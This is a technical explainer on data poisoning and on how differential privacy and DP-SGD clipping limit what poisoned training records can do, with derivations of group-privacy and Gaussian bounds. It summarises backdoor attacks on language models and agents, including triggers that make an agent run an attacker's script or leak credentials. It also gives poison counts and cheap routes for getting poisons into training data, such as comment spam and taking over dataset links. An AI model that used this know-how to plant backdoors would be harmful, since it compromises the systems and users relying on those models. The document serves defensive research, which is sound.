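# Differential privacy and gradient clipping as limits on what poisoned training data can do

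## Data poisoning, differential privacy and how DP-SGD works

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training records so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wishes. Each such record is called a poison. Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on an analysis of data that limits how much the result can depend on any single record. Its purpose is to protect the people behind the records, but it also limits poisoning, because an attacker who plants one poison is trying to make the result depend on that record.

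Poisoning is older than modern deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST's taxonomy also lists attacks outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let their later messages through. The attackers didn't have to break into these systems, because the systems learned from whatever the public sent them.

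### Goals and methods of poisoning

Some attackers just want to make the model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and other researchers call it indiscriminate poisoning. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives an image or text the wrong label but leaves its content unchanged. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped labels at random in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from about 90% to 83%, while a random forest lost less than one percentage point. The attacker has to corrupt a lot of data to do modest damage, and anyone who tests the model on clean data will notice the loss.

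Targeted poisoning tries to change a model's output on one chosen input, or a narrow group of inputs, without affecting the rest. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attack on a vehicle classifier, flipping 48 labels from truck to car (0.5% of the training set) caused the model to misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the training data, so the flipped labels covered roughly one truck in six. The rarity of trucks also hid the damage, since even a total failure on 3% of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most about three points.

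A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square on 5% of their training images and relabelled them as class 0. The resulting models classified 96.7% to 100% of stamped test images from other classes as class 0, and accuracy on unstamped images changed by less than a percentage point. Unlike a targeted attacker, a backdoor attacker must be able to alter the input when the model is used, but can then redirect any input.

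Flipped labels have a weakness: a person who looks through the data can see that they are wrong. A clean-label poison carries a label that looks correct, and the attack hides in small changes to the image itself. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built such poisons by feature collision. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer decides the class from those. The attacker takes a target image t, picks a base image b from the class into which t should fall, and searches for the image x that minimises

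‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in the network's features. The second keeps it looking like the base image, so that a human labels it accordingly. Training then shifts the boundary between the classes until the poison lies on the side its label demands, and the target, sitting next to it, ends up there too.

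Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a network with every layer frozen except the last, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish. A single poison among 1,801 training images succeeded in all 1,099 trials. This setup favored the attack because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, it learned to move the poison's features back among those of its labeled class, and the attack needed about 50 poisons to succeed up to 60% of the time.

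*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, a poisoning attack that works against networks trained from scratch. A record's gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that record would change with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A human checks the labels, so the attacker cannot insert the target image with a wrong label. Instead, the attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target would. Each training step on the altered images then also trains the model to give the target the wrong label. When Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 8, the attack succeeded against a standard network 80% of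 the time.

These methods look different, but poisons must all act through gradients if the model learns by them. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found in experiments that poisons tended to produce longer gradients than clean records, and that these gradients pointed in different directions. A defence that limits the effect of every record's gradient therefore doesn't need to identify the poisons.

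### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy makes any output of an analysis "essentially" equally likely whether or not a given individual's record is present, as Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, put it. To make that exact, let M be a randomised training procedure, let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

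Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of training sets, taken in either order, and for every S. The probabilities come from the randomness inside the procedure. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The term δ allows for a small probability that the multiplicative limit fails, and Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records.

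If ε = 1 and δ = 0, an outcome with a probability of 1% on one training set has a probability between 0.37% and 2.72% on its neighbour, because e is about 2.72. A probability of 10% can rise to 27.2%. Multiplying 50% by 2.72 gives 136%, which is no limit at all, so the useful limit for an outcome at 50% comes from applying the inequality to the opposite outcome. If an attack fails half the time on clean data, changing one record cannot push the failure rate below 50% / 2.72, or 18.4%, so the attack succeeds at most 81.6% of the time. Raising δ to 0.00001 would loosen these limits by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

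Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can verify it by inspecting a finished model. Useful training also needs randomness to satisfy it. If changing one record changes the result of a deterministic procedure, the probability of the old result drops from one to zero, which no ε permits unless δ is 1. Ordinary training has some randomness, in the starting parameters and the order of the data, but this doesn't guarantee a limit on how much one record can affect the result.

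Two properties make the definition practical. One is post-processing, which Gaboardi states in *Differential Privacy*. If M is private, so is any function f applied to its output. This holds because f(M(D)) lands in a given set exactly when the model M(D) lands in the set of models that f maps there, and the definition already covers every set of models. Post-processing matters for poisoning because a model's answer to the attacker's chosen image is a function of the model, so the limit on models also applies to answers. The limit still holds if someone later compresses the model or trains it further on other data, as long as nobody goes back to the original records.

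The other property is composition. Two private procedures run on the same data, with parameters ε₁ and ε₂, together satisfy differential privacy with at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the second uses the output of the first. The δ terms add up in the same way. A long computation built from small private steps therefore has a guarantee for the whole, but simple addition gives a loose bound when there are many steps. Ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each add up to ε = 100, which allows probabilities to grow by a factor of e^100 and is no useful guarantee. Better theorems give tighter bounds because the privacy losses of separate steps rarely all reach their maximum together. For gradient training, the total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

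### One step of DP-SGD

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The trainer averages the gradients of a small batch of records, moves the parameters a short way against that average, and repeats. SGD doesn't limit the length of a record's gradient, so one unusual record can dominate a batch. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues refined earlier methods into DP-SGD, a differentially private version that changes the steps between computing the gradients and moving the parameters.

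A step begins with sampling. Each of the N training records enters the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate, so the batch holds about qN records. The trainer computes a separate gradient g for every record in it, where ordinary training needs only the average. Then comes clipping, which replaces each gradient by

g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the clipping norm, the greatest length allowed. A gradient no longer than C passes through unchanged. A longer one shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients and then adds to each coordinate of the sum an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Dividing by the expected batch size qN turns the noisy sum into a noisy average, and the parameters θ move against it by an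 amount that the learning rate η sets:

new θ = θ − η · (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / (qN)

A model with two parameters and a batch of two records shows the effect of clipping. Let C = 1. The first record has the gradient (1, 0), of length 1, and the second has (−6, 8), of length 10. Without clipping, the sum is (−5, 8), which is negative in the first coordinate even though the first record's gradient is positive there. With clipping, the second gradient becomes (−0.6, 0.8) and the sum becomes (0.4, 0.8). The second record still contributes, but its gradient is now no longer than the first. Many trainers clip the batch average for stability. That would not have helped here, because it would have shortened the combined gradient but left it pointing in almost the same direction as the second record's gradient.

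Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum, and the noise makes that change harder to detect. Adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the largest possible shift is 1/σ standard deviations, or a quarter of one when σ = 4. This ratio doesn't depend on C, because doubling C doubles both the largest shift and the noise. The model can still learn from clean records because their gradients tend to point in similar directions. A thousand gradients clipped to length C that point the same way add up to a length of 1,000C, while the noise in any one coordinate stays at σC.

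A poison also acts indirectly, by moving the parameters and so changing the gradients that clean records produce at every later step. The guarantee covers this too. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual analysis treats the algorithm as if it published each noisy sum, with the parameters following from those sums by post-processing. The earlier noisy sums therefore determine the current parameters, so for any given values of those sums, the clean records contribute the same gradients with or without the poison, and only the poison's own clipped gradient differs.

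### What a privacy accountant does

A privacy accountant is a procedure that calculates the privacy loss from each training step and accumulates it over the whole run. It takes the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and a chosen δ, and returns an ε without examining the model. A better accountant can prove a much smaller ε for the same training run. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26 with their new moments accountant, while the best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34. This lowered e^ε, the limit on how much one record can multiply a probability, from about 11,400 to 3.5.

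Accountants can now compute a training run's privacy profile, the full curve of ε and δ pairs that it satisfies, to arbitrary accuracy, according to Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. They argue that the customary single pair gives an incomplete and potentially misleading picture. A mismatch between accounting and training can do greater harm. Most accountants assume that records enter each batch independently, whereas most training software shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches. Chua and colleagues showed that the true privacy loss under shuffling can be substantially higher than the figure calculated under the independence assumption. A limit on poisoning derived from such an ε is too optimistic by a corresponding amount.

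### From privacy to poisoning

A privacy attacker tries to learn about a training record from the model, while a poisoner tries to steer the model by choosing a record. Both need the model to depend noticeably on that record, and differential privacy limits this dependence whatever the attacker's aim. NIST accordingly remarks that the defence against poisoning "follows directly from the definition". In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved limits on how far an attacker can shift the distribution of trained models by changing a fixed number of records. Their attacker knows the entire training set, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the random values drawn. The limits hold even against this attacker because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those in which the changed record is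 the worst possible one.

The guarantee is strongest for a single record and weakens rapidly as the attacker controls more records (this is group privacy, derived later). Differential privacy is designed this way so that an analysis can still learn patterns shared by many records. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding should survive the withdrawal of any one participant, and a private analysis should still reach it. A trigger that appears in 5% of the training images is much the same kind of pattern, so a model trained with differential privacy can learn it too.

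Claims that private training defends against poisoning rest on two kinds of evidence, proved bounds and observed drops in attack success, which are easy to confuse. A proved bound limits how often any attack within stated limits can succeed, including attacks nobody has yet invented. It fails only if its assumptions do, for instance because the attacker controls more records than the bound allows for or because the privacy accounting does not match the code. An observed drop shows that particular attacks did worse against a particular model. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues used private training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to reduce the success of their own poisons to below 15%, but validation accuracy fell by over 20%. Hong and colleagues saw attacks weaken even when DP-SGD's ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Such results can be useful to a defender, but poisons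 designed with the clipping and noise in mind may work better than those the researchers tried.

A proven bound sets an upper limit on what the best attack could achieve, and a successful attack sets a lower limit. When Ma and colleagues attacked private learners directly, their attacks worked once there were enough poisoned examples, but had less effect than the theory permits. Either a better attack or a tighter proof would close that gap, but we can't tell which from the experiment alone.

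## Specifying the attack: what counts as one record and how many are poisoned

Before computing how far differential privacy limits a poisoning attack, a defender has to decide what counts as one record, what the attacker may do to a record, and how many records, k, the attacker controls. These choices can change k more than tenfold for the same attack on the same model.

### The protected unit

Every privacy guarantee protects a unit of data that the trainer chooses. For an image classifier, the unit is normally one labelled image. Text offers more choice, since an example may be a whole document or only part of one. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to private synthetic data, distinguishes units that hold one example from units that hold everything a user contributed. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024), a study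 of machine translation, used sentences of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) as its small unit and conversations of up to 1,700 tokens as its large one.

If one person writes 200 poisoned posts from one account, k is 200 when the unit is a post and 1 when the unit is a user. User-level privacy therefore removes the advantage of writing more posts, but it doesn't stop someone from opening 200 accounts. It also requires the trainer to know who wrote what, which is rarely possible with text scraped from the web. Most research on private language models has protected single records instead, according to *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). In federated training, where clients compute updates on their own data, the unit can be a client's whole contribution, and k is then the number of malicious clients.

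Language models usually train on sequences of fixed length. The trainer joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces, so one document can end up in several units. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that averaged 1,680 tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, a document of that length spans two sequences, or three if it starts more than 368 tokens into the first. The average over random starting positions is 2.64, so 250 poisoned documents become about 660 poisoned sequences.

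Repeating documents in the training data multiplies k again. Trainers often sample their better sources several times. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model pretrained with differential privacy, treats repeated sequences as separate units, although a document could enter the training data up to seven times. Seven copies of each of the 250 documents would bring k to about 4,600.

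Inserting a document can also shift where all the text after it is cut into sequences, which changes sequences that contain no poison. The figure of 660 holds only if the clean corpus used for comparison has harmless text of the same length in place of the poison.

### Adding, removing and replacing records

Two training sets can "differ in one record" in more than one way. Under add/remove adjacency, one set contains a record that the other lacks. Under replacement adjacency, also called substitution or edit adjacency, the sets are the same size but one record has different contents. Some papers call the resulting guarantees unbounded and bounded differential privacy, respectively, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) explains. Zero-out adjacency replaces a record with a blank that contributes nothing to the gradient sum. For DP-SGD, the analysis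 is the same as for add/remove, according to *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024).

The difference matters because most software for private training reports ε for add/remove, as Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, point out, while many poisoning attacks replace records. Flipping a label is a replacement, and so is altering the pixels of an existing image. To get from the clean training set D to the poisoned set D′, take the original record out, which leaves a smaller set D⁻, and then put the poison in. Applying the add/remove guarantee to each step gives

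Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D⁻) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

Under add/remove adjacency, replacing one record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. If ε = 1, a replacement can multiply a probability by up to 7.39, compared with 2.72 for a single addition. An attacker who alters 500 existing images makes 1,000 changes, so the bound should use 1,000.

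The same doubling occurs within a training step. Replacing a record whose gradient has the full clipped length C with one whose gradient has the same length but points the opposite way moves the sum of clipped gradients by 2C. Removing a record can move it by at most C, and the noise is the same in both cases. Pradhan and colleagues built such opposing pairs and tried to tell which of the two records a model had been trained on. They succeeded more often than the add/remove guarantee would allow, but within the limit computed for replacements. They also show that an accountant that handles replacement directly gives a tighter figure for DP-SGD than the doubling rule, so a defender who expects altered records should use one if possible.

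Changing the baseline can also avoid the doubling. Suppose the attacker alters 500 of 50,000 images. The poisoned set is 1,000 steps from the original 50,000 images but only 500 steps from the 49,500 unaltered ones. The defender can therefore use k = 500, provided that the baseline success p0 (how often the attacker's goal occurs without any poison) refers to training on those 49,500. Removing 1% of the data often changes p0 little, but the attacker may choose which images to alter, so p0 has to be low for whichever images remain.

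Published privacy figures don't all assume the same kind of change. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) notes that the original analysis of DP-SGD in the framework behind Gaussian differential privacy assumed replacement, while later work mostly assumed add/remove. Failing to double k for an add/remove figure can make the bound false, and doubling it for a figure that already covers replacement makes the bound weaker than necessary.

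### How many poisons an attack needs

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget against image classifiers as a percentage of the training data. One per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 500. Geiping and colleagues altered only 0.05% of ImageNet, but that is about 640 images because ImageNet has 1.28 million. Differential privacy guarantees depend on the number of poisoned records, so for this purpose the ImageNet attack is larger than one that poisons 1% of CIFAR-10.

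If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, language models trained on more text are harder to attack, because few attackers could supply that share of a huge corpus. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers do need a fixed percentage by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

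The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then had the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a working attack. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so diluting them more than twentyfold made no visible difference.

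The same pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

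A defender who relies on differential privacy is better off if an attack needs a constant number of poisoned records, k, than if it needs a constant percentage of the data, which would make k grow with the dataset. When k is constant, a larger dataset helps the defender, because at the same batch size each record enters a smaller fraction of the batches and ε falls.

However, the number 250 applies to one simple behaviour and to models straight out of pretraining. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to become agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was supposed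 to make the agent download and run the attacker's script, and they counted a prompt as a success if the agent did so in any of 32 attempts.

The attack never worked with 250 poisoned documents, and with 2,500 it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, it succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but on only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on two and a half times as much text. The extra text seems to have diluted the poison, although these were single runs, and results with more poisoned documents varied severalfold between seeds. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the script on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary file path, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters.

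Fine-tuning attacks need fewer poisoned records. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to send out the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and usually did with about 1,000 or more. As in the earlier work, the poisoned share of the data didn't predict success. 750 poisoned conversations failed even when they made up 49% of the data. Success also depends partly on chance in training. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

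Simpler goals need even fewer poisoned examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used input length as the trigger, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *PoisonForge* (2026) steered a model's answers on a chosen task with 10 examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data. Mentioning the attacker's chosen name or year five times in each example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate, though each example still counts as one record.

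Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier on 500 images that carried a white patch and the wrong label 7. The patch made the model misread other digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. They attribute this to the model learning from the clean images that the patch, not the digit, goes with the label 7. They too found that an attack needs some minimum number of poisons, however much clean data there is.

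None of this applies to attackers who only want to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows C·r^a, where r is the share of poisoned tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the experiments. For this goal, then, k grows with the dataset. If the constants stayed the same, an attacker would need about ten times as many poisons to do the same damage to a model trained on ten times as much data.

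### How many records an attacker can reach

Attackers can get poisoned text into a web corpus through public comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much pretraining data, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated poisoned comments to avoid tampering with real sites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the extracted comments passed language and quality filters. Multiplying those three rates gives a 0.13% chance that a poisoned comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data.

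At that rate, 250 poisoned pages require about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need roughly 6,300 attempts. The comparison with Souly and colleagues is loose because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words and the gibberish documents were many times longer. The estimate also assumes that sites with comment sections don't block bots.

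Some ways to poison a dataset are much cheaper. Many image datasets are lists of links, so an attacker can take over an address on the list and serve different content to anyone who downloads the dataset later. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would cost about $60. The dataset holds 400 million captioned images, so k would be 40,000.

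The table treats every poisoned record as an addition to the training data. If the attacker alters existing records instead, k doubles when the guarantee is defined for adding or removing one record and the baseline includes the originals, because each alteration then counts as one removal and one addition.

| Setting | Protected unit | Plausible k |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned | Image | 500 |
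| Captioned images downloaded from links | Image with caption | 40,000 |
| Pretraining, gibberish backdoor | Document | 250 |
| The same 250 documents after cutting | 1,024-token sequence | About 660, or 4,600 with seven copies of each |
| Pretraining, backdoor in a command-line agent | Document | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Fine-tuning a language model | Example or conversation | 10 to 1,000 |
| Posts on a platform | User | Number of accounts the attacker runs |
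| Federated training | Client | Number of malicious participants |

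## Deriving the limit on k poisoned records from the privacy of one

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, but most poisoning attacks change dozens or thousands. Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that holds when k records change. Its proof requires no new assumptions about the training procedure. The proof turns the clean training set into the poisoned one by changing one record at a time, and applies the one-record guarantee at each step.

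### Changing one record at a time

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a dog as a fish. Let S be the set of models that would do this, so the attack succeeds if training produces a model in S. Let D₀ be the clean training set, D₁ the set after one change, and so on up to the fully poisoned set D_k. For each i from 0 to k, let pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model in S. The baseline probability of success, without any poisoning, is p₀.

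Under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, one change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε. So p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀, and p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀. After k changes,

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀

With p₀ = 1% and ε = 1, the limit is 2.7% for one poison, 7.4% for two, 20.1% for three and 54.6% for four. With ε = 0.1, it first passes 50% at k = 40. The limit depends on k and ε only through their product, so if ε is divided by ten, it takes about ten times as many poisons to reach the same limit. Dividing p₀ by ten helps much less. At ε = 0.1, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% moves the 50% point from 40 poisons to 63.

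When δ is above zero, each change can also add δ to the probability, and every later change multiplies what the earlier ones added. Extending the earlier two-step calculation for a replaced record to k changes gives

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

= e^(kε) · p₀ + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) applies this formula to attackers who insert several poisoned records. For large k, the δ term can add more to the limit than the baseline does. If ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and k = 10, and the attack succeeds by chance once in a million clean training runs, the baseline contributes 2.2 percentage points to the limit and the δ term contributes 12.8.

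The formula can give limits above 100%, which rule nothing out. As with one record, a second limit comes from the probability that the attack fails, which with δ = 0 is still at least e^(−kε) · (1 − p₀) after k changes. Using the lower of the two limits at each step gives the tightest result. In the example with ε = 1, the fifth poisoned record then raises the limit from 54.6% to 83.3%, where the simple formula gives 148%, and the sixth raises it to 93.9%. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove that this step-by-step limit is the best possible in general, so improving on it requires knowing more about the training procedure than its ε.

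If ε covers only adding or removing a record, replacing a record again counts as two changes in the group formula, as Steinke and Steinke note in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025). Counting is harder if the trainer first builds a dataset by drawing records at random with replacement, because one poisoned record can then appear several times. *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) chooses a number r, treats the poisoned record as r changes, and adds to the limit the probability that it appears more than r times. If the trainer makes 50,000 draws from 50,000 records, a given poisoned record has about a 0.06% chance of appearing more than five times, so the defender can count it as five changes and add 0.06 percentage points to the limit.

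### The theorem of Ma, Zhu and Hsu

Some attacks have no clear line between success and failure. An attacker may want the model's parameters as close as possible to chosen values, or the lowest possible error on examples with false labels. Ma and colleagues describe such goals with a cost, a number that falls as the trained model gets closer to what the attacker wants. For the first goal, it could be half the squared distance between the model's parameters and the chosen values. Training is random, so they use the expected cost J, the average cost over the models that training on a given dataset might produce.

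Their theorem for pure differential privacy covers any cost that is never negative. If the attacker changes at most k records, then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

The proof begins with a single changed record. Pick any threshold a of zero or more. The models whose cost exceeds a form a set, so the privacy guarantee applies to them:

Pr[cost > a after clean training] ≤ e^ε · Pr[cost > a after poisoned training]

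If we plot each of these probabilities against a, the area under each curve equals the average of the quantity, provided the quantity is never negative. The curve for clean training is never more than e^ε times as high as the curve for poisoned training, so the area under it is at most e^ε times as large. So J(clean) ≤ e^ε · J(poisoned), and dividing both sides by e^ε proves the theorem for one record. Repeating the argument for each of the k changes multiplies the factors, which gives e^(−kε) for k records.

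Rearranging the theorem shows how many changes an attacker needs. To cut the expected cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

records, rounded up. At ε = 0.1, that means at least 24 changes to cut the cost to a tenth, and 47 to cut it to a hundredth. No finite number of changes can bring it to zero if it was above zero on clean data.

The earlier limit on failure is the special case where the cost is 1 when an attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. For other costs, the theorem gives less detail because it limits only an average. If poisoning halves the expected cost, the attack may have worked perfectly in half of all training runs or partly in every run.

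An attacker who only wants to do damage tries to raise some measure of the model's error, such as its average error on a test set. The same argument shows that k changes can multiply the expected damage by at most e^(kε). Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe this result as a guarantee about overall accuracy, in contrast to later methods that certify individual predictions.

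### Why δ lets the expected cost reach zero

When δ is above zero, the theorem also requires the cost to have a maximum, B. Without one, a very rare outcome with a very high cost could account for almost all of the clean average. If its probability were below δ, the guarantee would allow a single poisoned record to eliminate that outcome.

Repeating the area argument with δ included gives, for one change,

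J(after) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(before) − Bδ)

Each change can therefore subtract Bδ from the expected cost as well as dividing it by e^ε. Division alone never reaches zero, but repeated subtraction of a fixed amount does. Once the cost has fallen to Bδ, the next change can remove all that is left. From the full version of the theorem, this happens when k reaches

(1/ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) · J(clean)/(Bδ))

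If the cost ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 on clean data, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the lower limit reaches zero at 86 changes. With δ = 0, the limit after 86 changes would still be about 0.00009. A limit of zero means the privacy guarantee no longer rules out an attack that makes the cost zero with 86 poisoned records, but it doesn't prove that such an attack exists.

### The Gaussian version

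DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which never satisfies pure differential privacy. Dong and colleagues defined a measure that suits Gaussian noise better. Suppose someone draws one number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean either 0 or μ, and an observer has to guess the mean from that number. A training procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if using the trained model to tell which of two neighbouring datasets it came from is at least as hard as guessing the mean. They consider μ = 0.5 to be reasonably private and μ = 6 to give almost no protection.

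The distribution with mean 0 represents training on clean data, and the one with mean μ represents training with one poisoned record. The upper tail is the event whose probability rises most between the first distribution and the second, among all events with probability p₀ under the first, because the larger a value is, the more likely it is under the higher mean relative to the lower one. For p₀ = 1%, this tail begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of 0. If μ = 0.1, the same tail begins only 2.23 standard deviations above the new mean, so its probability rises to 1.30%.

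Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(1%) = −2.33. One poison can raise Φ⁻¹ of the success probability by at most μ. A second can raise it by another μ, so after k poisons

p_k ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ)

Dong and colleagues prove that μ for one record becomes kμ for k records, and that no tighter rule holds in general. From a baseline of 1%, the limit passes 50% when kμ exceeds 2.33, which first happens at k = 24 if μ = 0.1.

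Pure ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 are different guarantees, so the 40 poisons allowed at ε = 0.1 don't show that Gaussian limits are looser. To compare the two formulas, we have to apply both to the same procedure. For a procedure with μ = 0.1, Dong and colleagues' formula for the privacy profile gives ε = 0.341 at δ = 0.00001. If the defender puts only this pair into the group formula, the limit passes 50% at k = 12, half the number that the Gaussian formula allows.

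The table gives the upper limit on attack success from a baseline of 1%. The last two columns describe the same training procedure.

| Poisons (k) | ε = 1, δ = 0 | ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | ε = 0.341, δ = 0.00001 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 12 | Over 100% | 3.3% | 60.0% | 13.0% |
| 24 | Over 100% | 11.0% | Over 100% | 52.9% |
| 40 | Over 100% | 54.6% | Over 100% | 95.3% |

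The Gaussian limit grows more slowly because each poison multiplies it by a smaller factor as the attack becomes more likely. The first poison multiplies a 1% chance of success by at most 1.30. After twenty poisons the limit is 37%, and the twenty-first multiplies it by 1.10. A fixed (ε, δ) pair with a small δ needs a large ε, because one record can multiply the probability of a rare outcome more than that of a common one. The group formula keeps applying the resulting large factor, 1.41 in the example, even when the attack is no longer rare.

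Choosing ε and δ to suit this attack gives a tighter limit. With ε = 0.14 and δ = 0.0039, which are also on the curve for μ = 0.1, the limit passes 50% at k = 20. This δ is far too large for a conventional privacy claim. The Gaussian formula gives a still tighter limit because it in effect uses the best pair at each step.

### Applying the limit to DP-SGD

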